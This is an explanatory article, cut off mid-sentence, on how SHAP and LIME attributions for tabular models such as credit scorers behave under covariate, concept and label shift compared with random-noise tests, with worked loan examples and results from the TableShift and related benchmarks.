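# How Explanations of Tabular Models Hold Up Under Data Drift, Compared with Random Noise

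## Attributions, drift and what it means for an explanation to be stable

Tabular models are machine-learning models that make predictions from rows of a table. A bank might use one to calculate a credit score from an applicant's income, debts and payment history. Many of the most accurate tabular models are large ensembles of decision trees or neural networks, and nobody can tell from their parameters why a particular applicant scored badly. Feature attribution methods are meant to explain a single prediction by giving each feature, such as income, a number called its attribution, which measures how much that feature contributed.

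US law requires a lender that refuses a loan to send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine one US bank's proposal to pick those reasons with an attribution method.

After a model is deployed, its input data change over time and come to differ from the data it was trained on, which practitioners call drift. In lending, for example, the applicants and the economy change, and the link between debt and default changes with them. Researchers have mostly tested explanations in a simpler way, by making small random changes to a row and checking that the attributions stay nearly the same. Whether the results of that test apply to drift depends on what an attribution is computed from and which of those components the drift affects.

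### Attributing a loan decision

Take a lender whose model uses two features, both in thousands of dollars:

score = 300 + 4 × income − 5 × debt

A model gives income a weight of 4 and debt a weight of −5, and an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 scores 400. The obvious attribution multiplies each feature's value by its weight, which gives income +200 and debt −100. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this implicitly compares the applicant with someone whose income and debt are both zero. A more useful comparison is with a typical past applicant, who has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and a score of 410. Compared with that person, the applicant gains 4 × (50 − 40) = 40 points from income and loses 5 × (20 − 10) = 50 from debt. The two attributions sum to −10, which is the difference between the two scores.

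Sums this clean depend on the model being a straight line. Suppose the lender adds a bonus of 20 points for anyone with an income above 45 and a debt below 15. The applicant's income now matters more when debt is low, so the contribution of income depends on whether debt has already entered the calculation. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, settles this by averaging. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work: an employee's share is the average extra profit that the employee brings, taken over all the groups that he or she might join. In a model the features are the employees and the prediction is the profit. Write D for the set of features and v(S) for the model's output when only the features in S are present. Feature i then receives

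$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

With two features, we average only two cases. Raising income from 40 to 50 while debt stays at 10 lifts the score from 410 to 470, including the bonus, a gain of 60. Raising it when debt is already 20 lifts the score from 360 to 400, a gain of 40. Income's attribution is the average of these gains, +50. The same steps give −60 for debt, so the 20 points that depend on both features are split equally between them.

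*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this rule into wide use under the name SHAP. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only the Shapley value meets three conditions together. The effects must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must have zero effect, and a feature's effect must not shrink when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact calculation is slow because d features form 2^d subsets, more than a million for 20 features. Their Kernel SHAP method uses a regression instead. It evaluates the model on a selection of subsets, then fits a weighted linear model that predicts the output from which features were present. With the right weights, which are heaviest for nearly empty and nearly full subsets, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. Faster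 versions exist for particular model types, notably tree ensembles.

LIME, an older method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), generates many variants of the row, runs the model on each, weights each variant by its closeness to the original, and fits a simple linear model with few features to the results. The coefficients of that local model are the attributions. For the applicant above, without the bonus rule, LIME fitted to raw incomes and debts would return slopes of 4 and −5, where SHAP returns +40 and −50. Neither is a mistake, because LIME estimates how fast the score changes near the applicant, while SHAP divides up the difference between the applicant's score and somebody else's.

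### Who the applicant is compared with

That "somebody else" comes from the reference data, often called background data, which can be a single row but is usually a sample of past rows. To compute the score "without debt", the method keeps the applicant's income, fills in the debt from each reference row in turn, and averages the resulting scores. For a linear model with weights w, this reduces to a formula given by Lundberg and Lee that explains much about drift. The attribution of feature j is w_j(x_j − E[x_j]), the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average.

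Under that formula, the attribution can change even when the applicant and the model stay the same. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows this with a model that only adds up four inputs, so its prediction for the row (1, 2, 3, 4) is 10. With a reference row of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 reference rows drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, they become −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Both sets are correct because each sums to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for its reference rows, but in the second set every input appears to lower the prediction.

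The choice of reference data therefore determines which question an explanation answers. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that the sample should match the contrast the user has in mind. A refused applicant, for example, may want a comparison with people whom the lender accepted rather than with the average of everyone who applied. Sample size also matters. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP values and feature rankings grew more consistent as the sample grew, though it tested only one dataset and one deep learning model. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between training data and the full dataset as negligible while the two have the same distribution, but explicitly makes an exception for a substantial shift between them, which is what happens under drift.

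Filling in missing values also requires a decision about correlated features. The method just described, the marginal approach, ignores any link between income and debt, so it may pair a very high income with a debt that no such earner has. The conditional approach draws only debts that are plausible given the applicant's income. The two approaches agree when features are independent, but otherwise the conditional approach shares credit among related features, including some that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not use body mass index, yet conditional Shapley values gave it high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. A change in the correlations alone can therefore change conditional attributions. For a linear model, marginal attributions respond only to changes in the feature averages.

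LIME has no such reference sample, but the distribution from which it draws its variants serves a similar purpose. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) review 105 works and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They want every study to report its reference and sampling choices along with its results.

### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the features and Y for the outcome, here whether the borrower repays. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

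$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves the other unchanged. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) set out the definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* after finding that authors used the same term for different concepts and also had several names for a single concept.

Covariate shift changes P(X) but leaves P(Y|X) the same. For example, if the lender opens a branch in an expensive city, its applicants now have higher incomes and larger debts, but a person with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 is as likely to repay as before.

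Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, when interest rates rise, a debt of 20 costs more each month, so the same applicant becomes more likely to default. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term only when P(X) stays the same, as does *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025). The wider definition, which includes any change in P(Y|X), fits deployed models better because a rise in interest rates can also change who applies.

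Label shift changes P(Y) but leaves P(X|Y) the same. For example, the share of borrowers who default might double from 5% to 10%, while the characteristics of defaulters and repayers stay the same within each group. Suppose that 40% of defaulters and 10% of repayers have large debts. By Bayes' rule, an applicant with a large debt had a 17% chance of default before the shift and has a 31% chance after it. P(Y|X) has therefore changed too, so label shift also meets the wider definition of concept shift. Label shift is the narrower term because it also requires P(X|Y) to stay the same.

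Different kinds of shift can also occur together. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies the case in which the new distribution equals the old one multiplied by a function of the features and a function of the outcome. The paper shows that any such change amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Which combinations occur in recorded data has to be determined empirically.

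### Four things that can change

A SHAP attribution depends on the row, the reference data and the model. A summary over many people also depends on the population of rows. Changes in these can have very different effects, as the loan model without its bonus rule shows. At the start, the population and the reference data both have an average income of 40 and an average debt of 10.

| What changes | New value | Income attribution | Debt attribution |
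|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | +40 | −50 |
| The row | income 52 instead of 50 | +48 | −50 |
| The population of rows | average income 60, average debt 25 | +80 on average (was 0) | −75 on average (was 0) |
| The reference data | average income 60, average debt 25 | −40 | +25 |
| The model | weights 3 and −6 after retraining | +30 | −60 |

A change in the row raises the question of whether two nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. Random-noise tests address this one.

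When the population changes, the first applicant's attributions stay at +40 and −50, because nothing in their calculation is different. The pattern across all applicants does change, and the question is whether the model now relies on its features differently for the people it scores. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) measures this as a distance between the attributions on earlier data and on new data. In one of its examples, a model adds two features, which swap ranges in the new data. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the distributions of attributions change.

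Changing the reference data changes whom the applicant is compared with. In the table, this reverses the signs of both attributions. Income counted in the applicant's favour against the old clientele, but it counts against the same applicant in a richer one. If the lender updates the reference data to match the new population, the average attributions return to zero, which hides a large covariate shift from anyone tracking those averages.

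After a model is retrained, the reason given for an earlier decision may no longer hold, which matters to people who act on it. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender who tells an applicant that low salary caused the refusal. The applicant then increases their salary, but the lender has meanwhile updated the model, and credit score is now the main obstacle. Attributions can also differ between models that seem interchangeable. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves that two models which agree on every realistic row must get the same attributions under the conditional approach. The marginal approach doesn't guarantee this because it also evaluates the models on unrealistic combinations of feature values.

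The literature has no standard terms for these distinctions. Meyer and colleagues note the inconsistency and choose "robustness" for a fixed model and "stability" for a changing one. Lin and colleagues use both words for both situations. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) use them as synonyms in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explanation methods, to refer to small perturbations of the input. Saying that a method gives "stable explanations" therefore means little without saying what changed.

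### Measuring how much an explanation changed

Most of the common measures come from a slightly different problem, in which two methods disagree about one prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement. Twenty-one named the set of top features as the most critical information, 19 cared about signs and 18 about the order. Twenty-four thought that raw values from different methods were not comparable. The measures also apply to one method used before and after a change, where the raw values are comparable as long as the model's output keeps its units.

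Suppose the lender adds two features, and an applicant's attributions change as follows.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | −50 | −55 |
| Income | +40 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −35 |
| Years in job | +10 | +10 |

Top-k overlap is the fraction of features that appear in both lists of the k largest attributions by absolute value. For k = 3, both lists contain debt, income and missed payments, so the overlap is 1. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Only debt does, so rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its attribution has the same sign in both lists. Income's sign differs, so sign agreement is 2/3. Some studies instead use Spearman's rank correlation over all features, which is 0.8 here.

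The overlap is perfect even though income now counts against the applicant instead of for them, which is the change they would care about most. High overlap is also easy to get when there are few features, since any two top-3 lists drawn from four features share at least two. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compares the top five of seven features on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, so the overlap there cannot fall below 0.6. Meyer and colleagues add a measure that is 1 if the two top-k sets match in both features and signs, and 0 otherwise, as it would be for the applicant above.

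The distance between attribution vectors takes into account the sizes of the attributions, which the other measures discard. The usual Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, here √(5² + 60² + 5² + 0²), or about 60 points. Its weakness is that it can be large even when the order and signs of the attributions have not changed, as would happen if every attribution doubled.

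None of these measures tells whether either explanation was correct. For that there is fidelity, also called faithfulness, which asks how well an explanation names the features that drive the model's output. A common test replaces the top features with reference values and records how far the output moves:

$$\Delta_k = \bigl|\,f(x) - f(x \text{ with its top } k \text{ features replaced})\,\bigr|$$

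In the two-feature loan model, resetting the applicant's debt to 10 changes the score by 50 points, and resetting income to 40 changes it by 40 points. An explanation that ranks debt first therefore does better than one that ranks income first.

However, fidelity has more than one reasonable definition, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model might give applicants 100 points if they have a high income, a guarantor or both, and 10 more for a long time in one job. For an applicant who has all three, removing income changes nothing, because the guarantor still secures the 100 points, while removing time in the job lowers the score by 10. The replacement test therefore ranks "time in the job" above "income" as an explanation. A sufficiency test, which keeps only the named feature and removes the rest,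 ranks "income" higher, because income alone preserves 100 of the 110 points and time in the job preserves 10.

Drift can also change an explanation because the replacement values come from the reference data. When the reference data describe the richer clientele, with an average income of 60 and an average debt of 25, replacing the first applicant's income moves the score by 40 points and replacing the debt moves it by 25. Income now matters more than debt by this test, whereas debt mattered more before. Both explanations are correct, because each compares the applicant with a different clientele.

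### Stable and wrong, changed and right

A method that gives every applicant the same explanation, such as "debt first, income second", is perfectly stable whatever the model does. It would pass any noise test and score 1 on overlap, rank and sign. This is why Agarwal and colleagues score faithfulness and stability separately.

Retraining provides less artificial cases. If the new model gives income a weight of 1 and debt a weight of −8, an accurate explanation has to shift towards debt, and an unchanged one would misdescribe the model. The applicant who spent a year raising their salary has still lost some of the benefit of that work, so Meyer and colleagues have good reason to look for ways of retraining that change the basis of the model's decisions less. Their remedy acts on the model, whereas keeping the explanation fixed while the model changes would only hide the applicant's loss.

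An explanation can also be faithful to the model while contradicting the process that produced the data. Agarwal and colleagues imagine data in which the outcome depends on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model may learn to rely on C and D and predict very well, and an explanation that names C and D is then correct. This makes faithful explanations of bad models useful. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. This flaw is hard to find in the raw data but easy to see once an explanation lists the ID as a cause of the prediction.

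The same distinction means that monitoring explanations can miss drift. Suppose interest rates rise while a lender keeps using a frozen model, one whose parameters stay fixed, and the applicants and reference data don't change. Debt now predicts default more strongly than the model assumes, so the model is wrong about its borrowers. Yet every attribution stays the same and remains faithful to the model, because attributions are calculated from the row, the reference rows and the model, without any data on who repaid.

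## What recorded shifts in tabular data look like

How often attributions miss drift depends partly on how often P(Y|X) changes in real tables, but research on shift long concentrated on covariate shift instead. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed a correction for covariate shift that gives each training row x the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

If the share of applicants with large debts rises from 20% to 40%, each past borrower with a large debt gets a weight of 2 and each of the others gets a weight of 0.75. The weights matter only when a model is too simple to represent the true relation, because a flexible model with enough data learns that relation without them. They cannot correct for concept shift, because reweighting past borrowers cannot show that a debt of 20 has become harder to repay.

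Moreno-Torres and colleagues attribute shift mainly to biased selection of the training rows and to environments that differ between times or places. Two large-scale benchmarks from 2023 measured how such differences affect tabular models.

### Fifteen tasks in TableShift

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from public data on lending, health, education, public policy and voting. They split each task's rows by one variable, such as region or school, then trained models on one part and tested them on the other. Their "shift gap" is the accuracy on the second part minus the accuracy on unseen rows from the first. Eight of the gaps for well-tuned tree ensembles were as follows:

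| Prediction | Variable that separates the rows | Shift gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home equity credit line | Outside estimate of risk | −22.6 |
| Person on a low income has health insurance | Disability | −14.5 |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Child has a high level of lead in the blood | Household poverty | −5.1 |
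| Person has diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| Person votes in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
| Employed adult earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which good models had a statistically significant performance gap between familiar and shifted rows, so the benchmark cannot show how often a shift is harmless. They compared 19 methods, including several designed to withstand shift, and none consistently beat ordinary tree ensembles. The specialised methods narrowed some gaps, but mostly by doing worse on the familiar rows.

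The size of the gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in the outcome rate, P(Y). Gardner and colleagues call any such change label shift, which they acknowledge is looser than the usual meaning. The correlation does not establish the cause, since the share of defaulters can rise because riskier people apply or because the same people find their debts harder to repay. In the credit-line task, repayment is likely to differ between the two sides of the split because the split separates borrowers by estimated risk.

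Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the gap and their measure of concept shift, but this is weak evidence against concept shift because the measure doesn't use the outcomes of the unfamiliar rows. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reuses the measure and describes its steps. A neural network learns the task from the familiar rows and then processes both the familiar and the unfamiliar rows. The measure is the distance between the network's internal values for the two sets, so it would stay at zero if the same kinds of applicants began to default more often.

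### How much of the loss comes from changed outcomes

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, also published in 2023, took a more direct approach and divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to P(X) and a part due to P(Y|X). Call the old population P and the new one Q, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates for people with features x in each. The method adds a third population, S, made up of people who are reasonably common in both. Its density is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x)). The rise in error then has three parts:

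$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P] = \underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{P to S}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed outcomes}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{S to Q}}$$

Suppose a lender's model misclassifies 10% of applicants with small debts, both before and after a shift. For applicants with large debts, its error rate rises from 20% to 30%, and their share of all applicants rises from 20% to 60%. The overall error rate therefore rises from 12% to 22%. In the shared population S, 36% of people have large debts. Moving from the old population to S adds 1.6 points of error, switching to the new error rates adds 3.6, and moving from S to the new population adds 4.8. The method attributes 6.4 points of the 10-point increase to covariate shift and 3.6 to concept shift.

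These shares depend on the choice of the common population S. The higher error rate would account for 2 points if S were the old applicants and 6 points if S were the new applicants.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to US census data on income, public health insurance and residential mobility, and to records of traffic accidents and taxi trips. Six of their seven main settings are natural shifts. They constructed the seventh by drawing 80% of the training rows and 20% of the test rows from younger Californians.

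| Task | Trained on → tested on | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
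| Income (constructed) | Mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

Across these settings, accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and test populations. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of those pairs according to the paper's results section, but 80% according to its introduction. Both figures cover only harmful shifts, so they exclude any covariate shift that a model handled well.

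Nearly all the pairs also compare different places. In the table's only comparison over time, covariate shift caused most of the loss, and Liu and colleagues report that among natural shifts, covariate shift was prominent only in those over time. The headline figure may therefore overstate the role of concept shift for a lender tracking its own applicants from year to year, though there are too few comparisons to be sure.

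They attribute the large amount of concept shift to variables missing from the tables. Census data list a person's education and occupation but omit much about the local economy, so people with the same entries have different incomes in California and Puerto Rico. This problem is rarer in image recognition because photographs usually contain most of what a person needs to label them.

To find where outcomes changed most between two places, Liu and colleagues fitted a separate income model to each, weighting both models towards the kinds of people found in both places. They then trained a small decision tree to identify where the models' predictions differed. The tree identified college graduates working in management, business and education.

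By contrast, the ready-made groups in popular datasets show little concept shift. Liu and colleagues trained a model on white men in Adult, a census dataset about income, and tested it on non-white women. Its error was close to that of the best model trained on non-white women. They found the same for splits by sex and race in four other datasets, including COMPAS. A researcher who uses such splits to stand in for drift will therefore see little of this shift.

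The two benchmarks' results also seem to conflict on whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy after a shift. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81, but they pooled easy and hard tasks, and a hard task tends to give low accuracy both before and after a shift. Liu and colleagues compared models within each task and found that accuracy in California explained only 19% of the differences in accuracy in Puerto Rico, while accuracy on mostly younger people explained 84% of the differences in accuracy on mostly older people.

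The same four researchers have since enlarged the study and renamed it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The August 2025 revision covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and concept shift is still the most common kind. Methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of underlying model mattered more than the robustness settings.

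Concept shift also cannot be measured for kinds of people who appear in only one of the two populations. If only the new population includes people with an income above 200, for example, the old data contain no default rate to compare with theirs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that for this reason existing definitions cannot rigorously measure concept shift on real data, and proposes one that still works when the two populations do not overlap. The percentages above are best read as estimates for the kinds of people found in both populations.

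### Newer models under the same shifts

Tabular foundation models have come into use since 2023. One of them, TabPFN v2, is a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. A lender, for example, gives it past applicants and their outcomes along with the new applicants, and it predicts the new applicants' outcomes without further training.

Cheng and colleagues compared TabPFN v2 with six other models on nine shifted datasets, six of them from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Concept shift dominated in three of those six and covariate shift in the other three. The tree ensemble XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both kinds of shift, but by less under covariate shift. On unshifted rows, TabPFN v2 was slightly more accurate in five of the six settings, so the shifts appear to have reduced its accuracy more than XGBoost's. The difference between the two kinds of shift may be partly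 due to the tasks, because all three concept-shift settings compare states or territories, while two of the three covariate-shift settings are constructed mixtures of younger and older people from one income dataset.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine foundation models, up to TabPFN v3, on three TableShift tasks. They report gaps of 0.003 to 0.060 in ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a repayer, above a random negative one. They conclude that every model got worse, although their breakdown by type of training data includes a few models that did slightly better on the shifted rows. Training on real tables instead of artificial ones did not shrink the gaps.

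These much smaller gaps are not directly comparable with the 22.6 points that tree ensembles lost on the credit-line task, because the units differ. If defaulters become more common and nothing else about them changes, a model still ranks repayers above defaulters as well as before, but its accuracy at a fixed cut-off can fall a lot.

How researchers split a table into training and test data also affects what they find. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 datasets, gives the example of two analysts with the same fraud records. One looks for fraud among past transactions and can test a model on a random sample. The other wants to block new fraud and has to test on transactions later than the training data, because a random sample would overstate how well the model will do. The benchmark also includes grouped splits, in which all the test rows come from hospitals, customers or countries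 absent from the training data.

Foundation models matched or beat older methods on most tables with up to 100,000 rows but did worse on larger ones. After adjustment for table size, they were still at a disadvantage on grouped splits but not on splits by time. Replacing the grouped split with a random one substantially changed the ranking of the models on two grouped datasets.

### Forms of drift in deployment

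The benchmarks mostly compare two fixed populations, but a deployed model receives a stream of rows. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual classification of drift by timing. Sudden drift replaces the old relation at once. Slow drift passes through intermediate stages or mixes old and new cases until the new ones predominate. In recurring drift, an earlier relation returns.

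*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) collects medical cases from earlier studies. Models that predicted deaths in intensive care failed to adapt to the new patients after the sudden change brought by the COVID-19 pandemic, while models of cardiovascular risk deteriorated over time. In fraud detection, deploying a model can itself cause drift, because fraudsters change their methods in response to it.

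Seasons are the standard example of recurring drift. Whether they count as concept shift depends on which features the table includes. If a model of electricity prices has the month as a feature, it can learn how demand relates to price in winter. Without the month, P(Y|X) seems to change every winter and change back every spring. Liu and colleagues' point about missing variables applies here too.

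Correlations can change while every column on its own looks the same. Suppose half of a lender's applicants earn 60 and owe 20, and the other half earn 30 and owe 5. Later the high earners owe 5 and the low earners owe 20. Each column has the same distribution as before, but the lender now has applicants with low incomes and large debts. Pullu and colleagues point out that tests which examine one column at a time cannot detect this. Neither 2023 benchmark isolates such a change, so neither measures how often it happens without other shifts.

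A change in who gets into the data is easier to document. Several TableShift tasks involve this kind of change, including the one with diabetic patients who reached hospital by a different route. Disability probably makes people less likely to answer some surveys, and in TableShift a model of insurance coverage lost 14.5 points when it moved between people with and without disabilities. Lenders create a similar problem when they refuse applicants, because they never learn whether those applicants would have repaid. If a lender relaxes its rules, its new borrowers include people unlike any in its repayment records.

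Whole columns can also disappear, for example when a sensor fails or a supplier stops providing a field. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for such changes, *TabFSBench*, and used it again in their evaluation of TabPFN v2. When 40% of the columns were missing and replaced with filled-in values, average accuracy on yes-or-no tasks fell from 84% to 62% for XGBoost, from 85% to 73% for TabPFN v2, and from 81% to 74% for a simple neural network. TabPFN v2 lost less accuracy than XGBoost on these tasks, although the evaluation describes it as especially vulnerable to missing columns.

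Sometimes data shifts only because it is recorded differently. If a data supplier starts sending incomes in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, an applicant's recorded income jumps from 50 to 50,000. On 1 October 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10, so a table that spans that date can contain the same illness under two codes.

Row identifiers can cause false alarms for a similar reason. Pullu and colleagues worked with a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish e-commerce company, in which some columns behaved like identifiers. The way the researchers sampled the table made those columns always look different, so a column-by-column test raised an alarm in every window, whether or not there was drift.

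### What independent noise leaves out

The usual random-noise test takes a row x and adds a separate random number to each feature:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a real shift as a map T that moves each point of the old population to a point of the new one, x′ = T(x). T can move every point the same way or move different groups in different directions, but it covers only changes in the features. Counting the changes in outcomes and recording described above, recorded shifts have six properties that independent Gaussian noise lacks.

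| Property | Example in a recorded shift | Under independent Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Common direction | Inflation raises most applicants' incomes | Increases and decreases cancel out on average |
| Dependence between features | Income and debt rise together | Each feature moves separately |
| Persistence | Next month's applicants differ from the old ones in the same way | Every row gets a fresh draw |
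| Concentration in groups | Outcomes change most for graduates in certain jobs | Every row faces the same noise |
| Valid category values | A tenant becomes an owner | "Tenant", stored as 1, becomes 1.13 |
| Changed outcomes | The same debt leads to more defaults | The test involves no new outcomes |

Small changes to individual values move the average much further when they all go in the same direction than when they are random. If the incomes of 10,000 applicants all rise by 2, so does the average. If each income instead receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 2, the average typically moves by about 0.02. Such noise also always spreads the values out and weakens the correlations between features. If it increases the variance of both income and debt by a quarter, a correlation of 0.8 between them falls to 0.64. An economic boom, by contrast, might make two features more strongly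 correlated.

A model can learn from shifts that persist over time. Helli and colleagues trained a version of TabPFN to extend past changes into the future, using artificial tables in which the causal relations change over time. On 18 datasets its average accuracy was 0.744, against 0.688 for the strongest competing methods. Eight of those datasets are artificial, which may make the model look better than it is, but Helli and colleagues also report an advantage on the real ones. Independent noise has no trend, so a model could not gain anything by extrapolating from it.

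Some real data contain random noise. Two blood pressure readings taken minutes apart differ, laboratory tests have limited precision, and people misremember their incomes in surveys. A random-noise test is useful for such features because it can show, for example, whether a patient would get the same explanation if the nurse took a second reading.

Even for measurement error, independent Gaussian noise is only an approximation. People tend to round their incomes, and a badly calibrated monitor can make every reading too high. Ordinary measurement error is already in the training data, so it counts as drift only if its size or pattern changes, as when a clinic replaces its monitors with less precise ones.

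## Why a systematic shift and random noise act differently on attributions

A linear model with independent features is enough to show how a common direction changes attributions. With a_j for the weight of feature j and μ_j for its reference average, the formula given earlier reads

$$\phi_j(x) = a_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

When an applicant's value for feature j changes by d, the feature's attribution changes by a_j·d, whether the change came from inflation or from a typing error. A shift that adds δ to everyone's value therefore changes every attribution, and so the average, by a_jδ. Independent noise with standard deviation σ largely cancels out across applicants, so the average over n applicants typically moves by only |a_j|σ/√n.

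### A loan model under a shift and under noise

Take a lender with the model

score = 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt

This time both features are measured in standard deviations from their past average, so a debt of 1 is one standard deviation above that average. Suppose the two features are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the same is true in the reference data.

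A common measure of a feature's overall importance is the mean absolute attribution. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so income has an importance of 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64 and debt has 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48.

Now let every applicant's debt rise by 1. For a standard normal variable Z raised by δ, the average absolute value is

$$E|Z+\delta| = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-\delta^2/2} + \delta\,[2\Phi(\delta)-1]$$

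where Φ(δ) is the share of a standard normal population below δ. With δ = 1 this comes to 1.17, so the importance of debt rises to 0.70 and overtakes that of income.

A fair comparison needs noise of the same size as the shift, which moves each applicant by a squared distance of 1. Adding noise with a variance of 0.5 to each feature moves applicants by the same squared distance on average, and it raises each feature's variance from 1 to 1.5. Both importances therefore grow by a factor of √1.5, to 0.78 and 0.59.

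| Change | Income importance | Debt importance | Average debt attribution, with sign | Applicants whose largest attribution is debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 | 41% |
| Debt rises by 1 for everyone | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.6 | 54% |
| Noise on both features (variance 0.5 each) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0 | 41% |
| Noise on debt only (variance 1) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0 | 52% |
| Debt rises by 1, reference data updated | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 | 41% |

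Equal noise on both features multiplies both importances by the same factor, so noise of any strength leaves their ranking in this model unchanged. A lender who ran only that test would conclude that the ranking was perfectly robust. The share of applicants whose largest attribution is debt also stays at 41%, although the noise changes which applicants are in that group.

The noise looks like the bigger disturbance when measured one applicant at a time. The shift moves each attribution vector by exactly 0.6, while the noise moves it by a root mean square distance of 0.71. The noise would therefore score worse on a test that measures only the typical distance between explanations before and after, even though only the shift changes the average explanation and the ranking.

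### Concentration and direction

Unlike the noise on both features, the shift has a direction and affects only debt. Noise on debt alone, in the fourth row of the table, has no direction but also reverses the ranking, with 0.68 for debt and 0.64 for income. So the ranking changes because the disturbance is concentrated in debt, not because the shift has a direction.

In fact a small shift and small noise on the same feature have almost the same effect on its importance. If s² stands for either δ² or the variance of the noise, then for small values

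$$\text{importance after the change} \approx \text{importance before} \times (1 + s^2/2)$$

The two agree because the absolute value discards the attribution's sign, and with it the direction of the shift. The average signed attribution changes in proportion to δ, so it still shows the direction.

This matters most when drift is slow. If debts rise by only 0.2, the importance of debt goes up by 2%, from 0.479 to 0.488, while its average signed attribution falls from 0 to −0.12. In a sample of 10,000 applicants, the change in importance is about 2.6 times its sampling error, and the change in the signed average is 20 times its own. A lender who looks only at feature importances could easily miss this drift.

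Noise cancels out this neatly only when the model is linear. Suppose the lender's model instead subtracts 0.6 × debt², so that unusually small debts count against applicants as well as large ones. The attribution of debt is then −0.6 × (debt² − 1). Raising every debt by 1 increases the average squared debt from 1 to 2, and so does adding noise with a variance of 1. Either change lowers the average attribution by 0.6. Random noise can therefore have a systematic effect where a model curves.

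### Updating the reference data

In the last row of the table the lender has replaced the reference data with recent applicants, whose average debt is 1. The attribution of debt becomes −0.6 × (debt − 1), and every population summary goes back to where it started. In general, the attribution changes by

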